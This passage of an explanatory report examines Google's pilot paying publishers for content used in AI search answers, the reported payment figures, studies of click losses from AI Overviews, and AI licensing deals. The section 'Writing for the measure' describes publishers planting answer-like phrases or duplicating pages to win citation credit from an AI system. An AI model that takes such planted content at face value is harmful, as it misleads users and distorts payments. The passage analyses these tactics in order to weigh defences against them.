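A method also needs a rule for sites outside the pilot, which presumably account for most retrieved pages, since only about 100 publishers are taking part. Suppose A is a participant and B isn't. Google could score every page but pay only A, which would give A credit for 0.2. It could treat B's page as already available, in which case A adds nothing and scores zero. Or it could ignore B's page entirely and give A the full 0.4. All three rules are defensible, and the choice between them could affect A's income more than its writers' work does.

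### From a score to a payment

The simplest way to turn scores into money is to share out the income from each answer. Ye and Yoganarasimhan propose this formula for an answer that brings in revenue r, of which the platform passes on a fraction β:

payment to i = β × r × (score of i ÷ the sum of all scores)

If the game answer earned three cents from advertising and Google passed on half, the sites would share 1.5 cents. A, B and C have equal scores, so each would get half a cent. For subscription income, under the same proposal, Google would divide the monthly total according to each document's average score over all queries.

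Because each score is divided by the sum of the scores, the sources share the same 1.5 cents whether they improved the answer by 0.6 or by 0.06. The deduction for what the model already knew therefore changes each source's share but not the total. With a fixed price per unit of contribution, the total would change too. At one cent per 0.2, the three sites would earn a cent each, and if a new model already knew the walkthrough, A and B would earn nothing and C would still earn one cent. Google hasn't presented the pilot as a share of revenue, so something like a fixed price is at least as likely. ProRata.AI splits its AI search revenue equally with its sources and scores their contributions, but Ye and Yoganarasimhan note that the details of its method are not public.

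The number of people who see an answer may also count. Suppose one page has a contribution score of 0.6 for an answer that 1,000 people see in a month, and another has a score of 0.02 for an answer that 100,000 people see. Multiplying the score by the audience gives 600 for the first page and 2,000 for the second. A specialist site could therefore earn less than a general one with a larger audience, even if it contributes much more to each answer.

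### Writing for the measure

Paying publishers according to any measure gives them a reason to write for that measure, and the four-word experiment is the clearest evidence of how little this might take. If Google paid by citation, a site could fill its pages with phrases that AI answers are likely to contain and be cited in answers it had no part in. The Batman cartoon shows that the site would not need to have its facts right. Khan and Bhuyan had an advantage over a real site because they copied words from an answer they had already seen, but anyone can ask a chatbot a common question and read the reply.

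The trick would fail against a method that scores sources by removing them. The model gave the same answer before and after the researchers planted the words, so removing the cartoon passage would not have changed the answer, and the passage would have scored zero. A method that rates how well a page supports the finished answer would be easier to fool, because the planted words resemble the answer.

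Copying is harder to stop. Ye and Yoganarasimhan argue that the Shapley value discourages duplicates because each copy adds little. That holds for the web as a whole, but a publisher can sometimes gain by copying its own page. If the owner of A puts the same walkthrough on a second site and Google's systems retrieve all three copies, each copy scores 0.133. The owner's total rises from 0.2 to 0.267, while B's score falls from 0.2 to 0.133. If A were the only site with the walkthrough, a second copy would gain its owner nothing. Google could prevent this by treating all of a publisher's pages as one source, or by removing duplicates before they reach the model.

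Ye and Yoganarasimhan think gaming would be difficult in practice, mainly because platforms keep their retrieval systems secret and publishers can't easily see what works. Their argument has some merit, and it gives Google a respectable reason for saying little about how it calculates payments, but the secrecy also disadvantages honest participants.

Google's guide says its spam policy also prohibits making separate pages for every variation of a question if the main aim is to manipulate AI responses. The guide advises publishers to write things that other sites don't have. It recommends against pages like a list of seven tips for first-time homebuyers, and prefers something like a family's account of why they waived a home inspection, with a look inside the sewer line. The advice is about visibility and doesn't mention payment, but the Shapley value would also be higher for the family's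 account, because the seven tips are on hundreds of other sites and the model can probably produce them without a source.

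## How much the pilot has paid and what participants say

The public figures on Google's payments come from The Information's report of 29 September 2026, by Alix Coutures and Catherine Perloff. The report describes four separate cases, which other outlets have often treated as one. Schwartz quotes the relevant passages word for word.

### The four reported cases

| Publisher | Payments | Compared with its business | Who told The Information |
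|---|---|---|---|
| One that joined early | More than $1 million a year | A bigger slice of revenue than in the next case | People familiar with the pilot |
| One that joined a few months before the report | About $50,000 to $60,000 so far | Not that much of its business | The publisher itself |
| Smaller sites | Less than $1,000 over several months | Not reported | People familiar with the pilot |
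| Several small to midsize sites | No dollar amount reported | Less than 0.1% of advertising revenue | People familiar with the payouts |

Only the $50,000 to $60,000 figure comes from the publisher that received the money. The last two rows may describe some of the same sites, but the quoted passages don't establish that.

The figures cover different lengths of time. The early participant's $1 million is a yearly rate, not a full year's income, because the tests had been running for less than a year. The second publisher's figure is a running total. That publisher was earning at a rate of $200,000 to $240,000 a year if "a few months" means three, or $100,000 to $120,000 if it means six. On a yearly basis, the early participant was therefore earning at least four times as much, and perhaps more than ten times as much.

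The comparisons also use different measures of revenue. The 0.1% is a share of advertising revenue, while the early participant's "bigger slice" is a share of all its revenue. For a site that earns most of its revenue from subscriptions, the same payment could be large relative to advertising revenue but small relative to total revenue.

It is also unclear whether "earned" means money already paid or the estimate that participants see in Search Console. The difference hardly matters for a participant earning $1 million a year, but a site that has accrued a few hundred dollars might still be waiting for its first payment.

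This section describes the pilot up to late September 2026. Google can change its rates or method at any time during the pilot, so payments from October onwards may differ considerably.

### Misreported figures

The most common mistake is to apply the 0.1% figure to all of the roughly 100 participants, when it applies to several small to midsize sites. Schwartz made this mistake in his headline and in a video, saying that participants received that share "on average", as Rijo reported.

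If $1 million were 0.1% of a publisher's advertising revenue, that revenue would be $1 billion a year. In the video, Schwartz noticed that the result would be improbably large, although he put it in the hundreds of millions. But The Information never applied the 0.1% to this publisher, so its report doesn't imply such high revenue. Rijo concludes that the 0.1% describes the bottom of the range. He overstates slightly when he calls the $1 million a "meaningful" share of the publisher's revenue. The Information reported only that it is a bigger share than the second publisher's, and nobody has reported how big that one is.

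Schwartz's article also merges two cases into one publisher that "got a $1 million deal" but earned less than $1,000 over several months. In the passage he quotes, the $1 million and the sums under $1,000 went to different participants. "Deal" is misleading too, since it suggests that Google agreed to pay a fixed amount.

Two other accounts changed the figures in smaller ways. Keys (2026), in *Google pays some news publishers as AI-generated results dominate search*, attributed the $50,000 to $60,000 to several "smaller publications" instead of one publisher, and changed less than $1,000 over several months to less than $1,000 a month. The second change matters more, because a reader could think that a site that earned $900 over six months had earned that much every month. Keys also described the early participant as large, but the passage that Schwartz quotes doesn't mention its size. Slashdot's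 *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results* (2026) reported that the early participant had earned more than $1 million "over a year", which presents a rate as a total already earned.

### What the lowest figure means for one site

Google's payments to some sites came to less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue. At that rate, a hypothetical site that makes $1 million a year from advertising would receive less than $1,000 a year from Google, or at most about $83 a month.

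Almost any other change in this example site's business would matter more than the pilot's payments. A 1% rise or fall in advertising income is worth $10,000, more than ten times what the pilot pays. If a lawyer charged $500 to read the Program Terms, the fee would take more than half of the first year's payments.

The publisher that earned $50,000 to $60,000 is probably a good deal larger than the example site, although no one has reported its revenue. The example site would make $500,000 from advertising in six months, so $50,000 from Google would equal 10% of that. Few owners would describe such a sum as not much of their business.

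The $1 million is a round number chosen for easy arithmetic, not an estimate of what participants make. A real site with the same advertising revenue might earn far more from the pilot, or nothing.

### What the figures cannot show

The four cases are consistent with very different average payments. Suppose that one publisher earns $1 million a year, one earns $150,000 and the other 98 earn $1,000 each. Google would then pay about $1.25 million a year in total, an average of roughly $12,500. If one publisher still earned $1 million but 30 earned $150,000 and 69 earned $1,000, the total would be about $5.6 million and the average about $56,000.

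Both versions are consistent with The Information's report, but higher totals are also possible because the report doesn't rule out a second publisher earning $1 million. In both versions, more than half the participants earn $1,000, far below the average. An invited publisher that knew the true average could therefore still badly misjudge what it would earn.

The cases also come from publishers and insiders who were willing to talk to reporters, and very high and very low payments make better news than ordinary ones, so the cases are not a random sample of the hundred participants. Many participants could be receiving $5,000 or $20,000 a year without any press coverage.

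Nobody can work out a price per answer either, because the number of answers is missing from all four cases and participants don't see it in their earnings panel. If the example site received $80 in a month, it would have earned a cent per answer for contributing significantly to 8,000 answers, or a tenth of a cent for 80,000.

The two lowest figures can't be used to estimate the smaller sites' advertising revenue. Dividing $1,000 by 0.1% gives $1 million, but both numbers are upper limits and may belong to different sites. For example, a site that received $600, or 0.05% of its advertising revenue, would have made $1.2 million from advertising over the same period, while a site that received $50, or 0.09%, would have made about $56,000.

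### Why payments differ so much

Size must explain part of the spread. A site with more pages and more subjects has more chances to influence an answer, so it should earn more dollars even if Google values each of its pages the same as anyone else's. But size alone would not make the payments a bigger share of revenue. They are a bigger share for the early participant than for the second publisher, which suggests that something besides size matters. The two may earn very different amounts from each reader, which would change the shares even if Google treated them the same.

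Publishers that joined later have had less time to build up a total, but the gap between the two largest cases remains when both are converted to yearly rates. Google may have offered early participants better terms, or it may have first invited the publishers whose content it used most. In the second case, early participants would be paid more because their content was more valuable to Google, and accepting sooner would have gained a publisher only the extra months of payment. There is no public evidence for either explanation.

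Subject matter is the best-supported explanation for why some sites earn more than others. According to Rijo's summary, The Information found that sites on niche subjects with committed readers, including anime and gaming, tend to earn more. This is a pattern across participants, whereas the explanations based on size and joining date rest on comparing a few cases. But the summary doesn't include how many sites the pattern covers, how much more they earn, or whether "more" means dollars or a share of revenue. It also doesn't identify the $1 million publisher's subject, so calling it a gaming site would be a guess.

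Even if the pattern is real, there are at least two possible reasons for it. Niche sites may have facts that neither other sites nor the model can supply, or people may ask Google a great many questions about games and anime. A site about antique clocks could earn well from the pilot despite its small audience if payments depend on how rare its facts are, but it would earn very little if they depend on the number of questions people ask.

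There is no direct evidence about uniqueness itself. A useful test would compare two participants of similar size that cover the same subject, one that does original reporting or testing and one that mostly restates what is available elsewhere, but no one has published such a comparison.

Google could also be varying the payments on purpose. It calls the scheme a learning pilot, and paying similar sites different rates is one way to learn what publishers will accept. That would produce both a wide spread in payments and monthly changes that participants can't explain. Payments calculated in good faith by an unstable method would look the same, as would ordinary shifts in what people ask. Since the reported figures fit all of these explanations, the spread isn't evidence that Google is treating anyone unfairly.

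### Complaints from publishers

Publishers were already complaining about the payments two weeks before The Information published any figures. Digital Matters' *Google's AI Contribution Pilot* (2026) recounts what two executives told Digiday anonymously. One called the early payments "peanuts" compared with advertising revenue, and the other spoke of "lowball numbers" too small to make opting in worthwhile. The second executive seems to have been weighing an invitation and may never have joined, so the remark may reflect expected payments rather than received ones.

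Neither executive gave a number, but their remarks are consistent with the lower figures in The Information's report and are unlikely to describe payments of $1 million a year.

The other main complaint is secrecy. "It's quite black box," an executive with knowledge of the matter told Davies and Guaglione, who didn't identify this person as a participant. Another executive, who is in the pilot, told them that Google should definitely be more transparent. Participants also told The Information about the unexplained monthly changes.

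No public source has reported how large those monthly changes are. In his video, Schwartz gave the example of a publisher receiving $500 one month, a few thousand dollars the next and $10 after that. Rijo points out that the example was hypothetical, so these figures shouldn't be treated as additional payment data.

Unexplained changes probably do the most harm to the publishers that earn the most. The example site's owner might not notice a drop from $80 to $40, but the early participant would lose more than $40,000 if its payment halved for a month, perhaps after it had hired writers based on earlier payments. Without an explanation, it couldn't tell whether to expect the money back.

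An executive at one participating publisher raised a different objection, that Google seems to be testing an arrangement in which it uses publishers' material first and then decides what the material is worth. Publishing the formula would answer the complaint about secrecy but not this one, because Google would still set the price alone. A publisher that disliked the price could leave the pilot but couldn't make a counter-offer within it.

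### Why publishers join anyway

The simplest reason is that Google used to offer cited sites no share of its advertising revenue, as Fortune (2024) reported. A site whose pages already appear in AI answers can now get some money for that use. For the owner of the example site, $900 a year is a poor return on the work of running a site with $1 million in advertising revenue, but the work is already done and the owner would otherwise get nothing for its use in AI answers.

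That reasoning assumes that accepting the Program Terms has no drawbacks for the publisher, but outsiders can't check this because the terms aren't public. It also ignores how each publisher's decision affects the others. The larger publishers that declined are betting that refusal will bring a better offer, and every site that accepts $900 makes that slightly less likely. A small site has little reason to care, since it might never get a better offer.

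Joining also requires no negotiation. Digital Matters argues that this is more important than the size of the payments, because earlier AI content deals required lawyers and an audience large enough to interest an AI company, whereas nearly every site owner already has access to Search Console. The argument is strong as a description of what the pilot could become, but for now Google chooses whom to invite, so having a Search Console account isn't enough to join. Digital Matters is also wrong that there is no contract to review. Participants have to accept the Program Terms, and they can't bargain for more.

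The example site could gain more from learning which kind of article Google's AI systems draw on than from the payments. If it used that knowledge to raise its advertising income by even 1%, it would gain $10,000. But there is no evidence yet that the articles that earn money in the pilot also bring in more visitors.

The participating executive who wanted more transparency gave Digiday another reason, saying in a passage that Slashdot reproduced that it could be meaningful for Google to set a precedent by exploring direct payments to publishers. Once Google has paid for open web pages in AI answers, it will find it harder to argue that such use deserves no payment. But if a hundred publishers accept less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue, Google can also cite that as the going rate when others ask for more.

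Google didn't directly address the amounts in its reply to Digiday, but it presented the payments as an addition to the visitors and tools that sites already get from it. If that is all they are, comparing them with a site's whole advertising income sets a standard Google never promised to meet, though this defence depends on Google continuing to send visitors.

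## Weighing the payments against lost search traffic

To make up for the visits a site loses to AI answers, a payment would have to equal the advertising income those visits would have brought in. As a share of the site's advertising revenue, that is:

needed payment = share of revenue from Google Search × share of that traffic exposed to AI answers × fall in clicks

A publisher can work out the first number from its own accounts. The other two are harder to estimate, because a site's records don't show who would have visited if Google had shown no AI answer. Researchers have tried several methods, mostly for AI Overviews. There is much less evidence on AI Mode.

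### Experiments

The best estimate of the fall in clicks comes from a randomised experiment. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States, who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two weeks in early 2026. The extension left Google's results unchanged for 396 of them. For another 374, it removed any AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

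The researchers revised their paper in June, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported the new figures. About 41% of searches triggered an AI Overview. On those searches, people who saw the overview clicked through to outside websites 0.37 times per search, compared with 0.62 times for people whose overviews the extension had removed, a drop the researchers put at 39.8%. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which suggests that the overview caused the difference. Both groups also searched about equally often, so those who saw overviews didn't make up for the lost clicks by searching more.

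Nearly all of the loss came from overviews at the very top of the page. The loss was clearest for informational searches. For searches aimed at reaching a particular site or buying something, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero, but there were fewer of these searches to measure.

The participants all used Chrome on a desktop computer and came from a paid-survey website, so the result may not hold for phones or for the general public. The researchers also counted clicks to every kind of outside site, including shops and forums, so a publisher's loss could be larger or smaller.

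Wikipedia provides a longer test with real traffic. Google made AI Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France until 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared search visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German versions of the same articles, and made a similar comparison with French. By the end of 2024, English search traffic had fallen by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French. (The figure of about 15% for Wikipedia in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) predates the October revision of this study.)

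These losses are much smaller than 39.8% partly because that figure covers only searches with an overview. Across all searches in the April draft of the experiment, people clicked 0.52 times per search with overviews switched on and 0.64 times with them removed, a fall of about 19%. The Wikipedia estimate is diluted further because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their visits fell by about 13%, which makes the two studies fairly consistent.

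### Browsing panels and industry data

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center studied a more representative group but did not control what people saw. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, they analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. About 18% of searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the overview on only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

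Google said the Pew research used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. One weakness is that the researchers collected the results pages in April, after the panel had made its searches, so some people may have seen a different page from the one in the data. But the gap in clicks remained after the researchers accounted for each person's habits and the length and wording of the search.

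Companies that sell search-marketing software and services have much larger samples. Law (2026), in *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%*, used data on 300,000 search terms from Ahrefs, where he works. Half showed an AI Overview in December 2025, and the other half were informational terms that did not. He compared the click-through rate of the top-ranked page in December 2023, before AI Overviews, with the rate two years later.

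| Search terms | December 2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, no AI Overview | 7.6% | 3.9% |
| AI Overview by December 2025 | 7.3% | 1.6% |

If the second group's rate had fallen only as fast as the first's, it would have been about 3.7% in December 2025. The actual rate was 58% lower.

By Law's figures, for every 100 clicks in December 2023, a top page has since lost just under 49 to the general decline and just under 30 more to AI Overviews, which leaves about 22. The 58% loss to AI Overviews applies only to the clicks that would have survived the general decline, so it doesn't support his claim that Google now keeps 58 of every 100 clicks that a top page could historically earn.

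Another reason the 58% is higher than the experiment's 39.8% is that it covers only the top-ranked page. In the April draft of the experiment, an overview at the top of the page cut clicks on the first result by about 48%, from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. In Law's data, the fall shrinks from 58% for the first result to 19% for the tenth.

December 2025 may have been an unusually bad month. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), an agency's study of searches related to 53 brands, found that the click-through rate on searches with an AI Overview fell to 1.3% that month but recovered to 2.4% by February. Two months of recovery aren't enough to establish a trend, but a publisher should be careful about treating the 58% figure as permanent.

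SISTRIX's *AI Overviews in Germany*, based on more than 100 million search terms, estimates that about 27% of searchers click the first result on an average results page, but only 11% do when there is an AI Overview. It estimates that websites in Germany lose 265 million clicks a month to the overviews, or 6.6% of all their clicks from ordinary Google results. The overall loss is much smaller than the fall for the first result because only about 20% of search terms show an overview, and the fall is smaller for results further down the page.

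Losses vary widely by subject. Recipe sites lose about 1% of their clicks, news and media sites 7.4%, parenting sites more than 24%, and some specialised health sites about 30%. SISTRIX suggests that recipe sites lose so little because people want step-by-step instructions, which a summary can't replace.

### Whether AI Overviews cause the whole difference

Google doesn't choose at random which searches get an AI Overview. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may be satisfied by a number on the results page, and might not have clicked anything even before AI Overviews. If Google shows overviews mostly for questions like that, simply comparing clicks from results pages with and without them will exaggerate how much the overviews reduce clicks.

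SISTRIX's comparison looks especially prone to this problem. Its average results page presumably includes searches for the name of a specific site, which nearly always lead to a click. Seer Interactive found a related problem. Click-through rates on informational searches without an overview rose from 2.9% to 4.0% during 2025, possibly because Google was adding overviews to searches that drew few clicks, leaving those that drew more in the group without overviews. If so, the gap between searches with and without overviews would widen even if no searcher changed their behaviour.

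Law's method can also underestimate the clicks lost to AI Overviews. In Seer Interactive's sample, 95% of informational searches that compared two things showed an AI Overview. These searches may have drawn more clicks than average before AI Overviews, since someone choosing between two cameras might have opened three or four reviews. If people who get used to AI answers also click less on results pages without an overview, Law's method counts that change as part of the general decline, not as an effect of AI Overviews.

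The bias seems modest for informational searches. Law's two groups had almost the same click-through rate before AI Overviews existed. The experiment allows a more direct check. In the April draft, people who saw Google's normal pages clicked 0.38 times per search with an overview and 0.63 times without one, or 40% fewer clicks with an overview. The randomised comparison in the same draft found a 38% reduction, so the simple comparison only slightly overstated the effect.

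Click-through rates can also fall without any loss of visits. In Seer Interactive's study, brands' impressions on informational searches where an AI Overview linked to them rose from 15.8 million in September 2025 to 33.1 million in October. Their clicks stayed at about 400,000 a month, so their click-through rate fell from 2.5% to 1.2%. A publisher that applied that percentage drop to its traffic would calculate a large loss that hadn't happened.

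A long decline in a site's total traffic is even weaker evidence. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review, but AI Overviews existed for only the last year of that period. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) shows that news publishers' direct visits and visits from search both declined after May 2024. AI Overviews can't easily explain the drop in direct visits.

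Some of the missing searches may have moved to ChatGPT. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed 45,386 American households and found that 20 to 30 weeks after they started using ChatGPT, they used ordinary search engines about 39% less. ChatGPT also sends people to websites much less often, with outside visits accompanying 5.4% of its sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Households chose when to start using ChatGPT, so it may not have caused the whole decline. When OpenAI opened its web search to people without accounts, the researchers detected no overall fall in ordinary searches among existing users. Still, Google's payments should not be expected to make up for any visits that publishers lost this way.

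### Google's reply

Google's main answer is that it still sends billions of clicks to websites every day, which could be true even if AI answers have caused a large loss. SISTRIX's figures imply that ordinary Google results in Germany alone would produce about 4 billion clicks a month without AI Overviews, and about 3.7 billion with them. Worldwide, the total could fall by a quarter and still be in the billions every day. Testing the publishers' complaint would require Google to publish click totals for the same kinds of sites before and after AI Overviews. Google generally avoids comparing its current traffic with the previous year's in absolute numbers, according to PPC Land.

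Google also says the remaining clicks are worth more. Liz Reid, who runs its search products, has called them "higher-quality clicks". In its May 2026 guide for site owners, Google wrote that AI search could bring visitors who "might be more inclined to engage with your site", as PPC Land (2026) reported.

The average quality of a site's visits can rise even as the site loses valuable visitors. Suppose 100 people visit a page, and 60 read it while 40 leave at once. If an AI Overview then removes 30 of the people who would have left and 10 of the readers, the share of visitors who read the page rises from 60% to 83%, but the number of readers falls from 60 to 50.

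Agarwal and Sen didn't find even that improvement in quality. They measured how often people went back to the results page, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. None of these differed noticeably between people who saw AI Overviews and people who didn't. SISTRIX did find that visitors who arrived through links in AI Overviews were more focused. Both findings could be right. Such links produced only about 8% of all clicks in the experiment, according to an article by Agarwal and Sen in ProMarket, so even better visitors from them would hardly change the average.

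Higher-quality visits would make up for a 40% fall in clicks only if each one earned about 67% more than visits did before. Google hasn't published figures showing an increase that large.

### The break-even payment

The example site makes $1 million a year from advertising. Suppose 40% of that comes from visitors sent by Google Search, 30% of those visitors would come from searches that show AI answers, and the answers cut clicks on those searches by half. The site would then lose 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6% of its advertising revenue, and would need a payment of $60,000 a year to make up for it. At the lowest reported rate, it would receive less than $1,000 a year.

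The assumptions make a big difference. The table shows the result with low and high values taken from the evidence.

| Case | Revenue from Google Search | Traffic exposed | Fall in clicks | Needed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 18% | 40% | 1.4%, or $14,400 |
| Middle | 40% | 30% | 50% | 6%, or $60,000 |
| High | 70% | 41% | 58% | 16.6%, or about $166,000 |

The exposure figures come from the 2025 Pew panel and the 2026 experiment, and the falls come from the experiment and Law's study. For the first column, Search Engine Journal reports that search, including Discover, accounts for 20% to 40% of referral traffic to most major publishers. The 70% is for a site that depends on search as heavily as Wikipedia does. Using these traffic shares for revenue assumes that a visitor from Google earns a site as much as any other visitor. The high case applies the fall for top-ranked pages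 to all the site's exposed traffic, which probably overstates the loss for most sites.

The formula starts from what the site would earn without AI answers. If the $1 million is instead what it earns now, after the loss, the middle case comes to about $63,800.

A publisher can instead use SISTRIX's estimates by subject if it thinks German searchers are similar to its own. These estimates cover losses across all of a site's Google clicks, so they replace the second and third numbers in the formula. With 40% of revenue from search, the example site would need about $4,300 a year if it published recipes, $29,500 if it published news and at least $96,000 if it advised parents. A payment of $900 would cover the loss for hardly any of the sites SISTRIX names. One exception would be a site like the weather service wetter.com, which loses only 0.18% of its clicks. The example site would need $720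 to offset that loss.

The pilot's larger payments could cover much more. In the middle case, $1 million a year would offset the losses of a publisher with up to $16.7 million in advertising revenue. That limit would be about $69 million in the low case and $6 million in the high case. The publisher that received $50,000 to $60,000 would have broken even in the middle case if it had made roughly $830,000 to $1 million from advertising over the same months. Neither publisher's advertising revenue is public, so it is unclear whether the payments covered their losses.

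All of these calculations use evidence on AI Overviews. Agarwal and Sen also sent a third group of participants to AI Mode for every search. Those who kept using it clicked 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 for people who saw Google's normal pages. Many in this group dropped out or found ways around AI Mode, so the researchers treat the result as exploratory. If AI Mode does reduce clicks further, the payment needed to offset lost traffic will grow as more people use it.

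### What the comparison leaves out

The formula covers only advertising, but a visit can also lead to a subscription. If one in every 2,000 visitors from Google takes out a subscription worth $60, that adds $30 per thousand visits. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a typical publisher might earn about $9 to $31 in advertising per thousand page views. A publisher with subscriptions could therefore lose twice as much as the formula suggests, or more. Other benefits of visits are harder to price. Agarwal and Sen write that publishers also use visits to learn what their audience wants and to build a reputation.

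A link in an AI answer may offset some of the lost traffic. In Seer Interactive's study of informational searches, brands got about 20,700 clicks per million impressions when the AI Overview linked to them, 9,400 when it didn't, and 33,500 when there was no overview. The link may not account for all of the difference between linked and unlinked brands, since Google probably links to pages that also rank well. But the formula uses an average fall in clicks, so a site that AI answers often link to may lose less than the formula estimates.

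A few sites may even gain. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) found that comments and the number of people commenting on Reddit increased after AI Overviews arrived. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that this may be because AI Overviews often link to Reddit, although Reddit doesn't usually rank near the top of ordinary results. The formula also can't account for someone who sees a site's name in an answer and visits it directly a week later.

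A more basic difficulty is that paying publishers for content used in AI answers doesn't necessarily compensate them for lost visits. Suppose a page ranks first for a question and gets 1,000 visits a month from it. Google then adds an AI Overview based on three other pages, and the top-ranked page's visits fall to 500. The pilot would pay that page nothing because it contributed nothing to the answer. One of the three other pages might rank ninth and have never had more than a few visits from that question. It has lost almost nothing, but it could earn money for its contribution.

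A payment can therefore be a fair price for use and still fall far short of a site's losses. The payments are low enough that some participants are probably not being compensated for lost visits. But judging whether Google is underpaying for the content it uses would require knowing what that content is worth to Google, or what other AI companies would pay for it.

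## Fixed-fee licences and Google's news programmes

Large publishers usually sell content to AI companies through negotiated licences. The publisher grants defined rights for a set period, often several years, and the company pays an agreed sum. These agreements come closest to a market test of what content is worth to an AI company, though the company may also be paying to avoid a lawsuit.

A licence can cover several kinds of use. Training rights let the company train models on the publisher's articles. Display rights let its products show users summaries or extracts. The publisher can also sell fresh access, supplying new articles as they appear so that the company's products can answer questions about today's news.

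Publishers can sell these rights separately. Le Monde's 2025 agreement with Perplexity, an AI search company, covers the use of articles in answers but excludes training, according to Press Gazette, a British journalism trade publication. The Associated Press sells Google a feed of real-time information for the Gemini app.

### Agreements with reported terms

Publishers and AI companies rarely disclose what a licence costs. Three of the largest reported agreements are:

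| Agreement | Signed | Rights | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and News Corp | May 2024 | Display of current and archived articles in answers, and use to "enhance" OpenAI's products | More than $250 million over five years |
| Amazon and The New York Times | May 2025 | Display of summaries and short excerpts, and training of Amazon's models | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Meta and News Corp | March 2026 | Retrieval of new articles for answers, and training on other content such as archives | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |

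The rights granted are better documented than the sums paid. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) lists the newspapers and websites covered by the first agreement and excludes News Corp's other businesses. Its wording about enhancing products is broad enough to include training. The $250 million figure comes from press reports, which TheWrap's *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal* repeats.

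The Wall Street Journal got the sums for the other two agreements from unnamed people familiar with them. The Greek newspaper To Vima carries the Journal's report on Amazon, and *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal* (Roush, 2026) quotes its report on Meta. In the Meta report, the Journal was covering its own parent company, News Corp. Meta and News Corp both confirmed the deal to TheWrap. The $50 million is a maximum, and nobody has reported what would reduce it.

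Some licences also include benefits other than cash. OpenAI's three-year agreement with Axios, signed in January 2025, gave the news site money to open four local newsrooms and let it build products with OpenAI's technology. A publisher comparing offers would have to estimate what these benefits are worth.

Amazon's payments equal nearly 1% of The New York Times's total revenue for 2024. The figure of less than 0.1% reported for some sites in the contribution pilot is a share of advertising revenue alone, so the two aren't directly comparable. Amazon is also buying more, since its licence allows training and includes recipes and sports coverage as well as news.

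### Renewals and the shift away from training

The clearest renewal of 2026 was by Future, the specialist publisher that owns Tom's Guide and Who What Wear. It announced on 3 December that it had renewed its partnership with OpenAI (Future, 2026). When Future signed the original agreement in December 2024, it said the payment was "not financially material". The renewal suggests that a publisher can find a licence worth keeping even when it pays little.

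The biggest agreements have not yet expired. OpenAI's five-year licence with News Corp runs until May 2029 if the term began at signing. Meta's licence with News Corp runs until at least March 2029. Amazon and The New York Times have a multiyear agreement of undisclosed length. Press Gazette's list of deals, which runs to the end of May 2026, adds new agreements and lawsuits as they happen, so a smaller licence could lapse unnoticed.

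However, Rob Kelly, who tracks AI licensing, found that training was becoming less common in the 99 deals he had logged by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Meta's agreement with News Corp is an exception.

One likely reason is that a publisher has more bargaining power at renewal when it sells access to new articles than when it sells training rights. A company that has trained a model on an archive already has much of what it paid for, but if it stops paying for new articles, its products soon lack that publisher's account of recent events. The contribution pilot, which pays for grounding, fits this shift.

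### Who gets a licence

AI companies have signed most readily with large publishers. In the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies, publishers have been picking one of two options*, one interviewee said OpenAI appeared to be signing one publisher per country, usually the largest, while Google was signing a handful more. Another argued that publishers struggle to influence the new market's standards because they are fragmented and negotiate with a few very rich companies.

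Some publishers are trying to fix that by working together. SPUR, a coalition that wants common standards for AI licences, gained several members in October 2026, including The New York Times, as Tobitt (2026) reported in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*. Common standards could save small publishers some legal work, but they wouldn't oblige AI companies to make them an offer.

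The reported sums also suggest that licence income is concentrated among the biggest publishers. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations $1 million to $5 million a year. Its agreement with News Corp averages more than $50 million a year, at least ten times the top of that range. If Meta pays the maximum, News Corp will receive over $100 million a year from two licences. The reported sums don't establish what share of all licence income goes to the biggest publishers, because most sums are secret and reporters are more likely to pursue the large ones.

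A licence might be worth more than its fee if it led an AI company's products to cite the publisher more often. That could happen because, for example, a direct feed lets the system read articles that are normally behind a paywall. But the terms that publishers have described don't promise more citations. Perplexity agreed to insert a link each time its answer engine uses a Le Monde article, and OpenAI agreed to "clear attribution" when ChatGPT draws on The Washington Post, but both commitments apply only once the system has chosen an article.

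AI companies tend to sign well-known publishers, whose articles would probably attract many citations anyway, so counting citations alone wouldn't show whether licences help. A better test would compare how publishers' citations change after they sign with how citations change over the same period for similar publishers that never sign.

### Google's three news programmes

Google runs three payment programmes for news publishers, all separate from the contribution pilot. Erickson gave the size of each in June 2026.

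The oldest is News Showcase, a feature in Google News. Google launched it in October 2020 with $1 billion for publishers, after most of a decade of conflict over whether it should pay to display snippets of their articles, according to *Why Google's $1 billion deal with news publishers isn't the end of their war* (Meyer, 2020). Google now pays more than 2,800 partners in 33 countries. Officially, the money is for content that appears in Google News, but Press Gazette notes that many people saw it as a way to win goodwill and political support. If they were right, the fees are a poor guide to what the articles are worth to Google.

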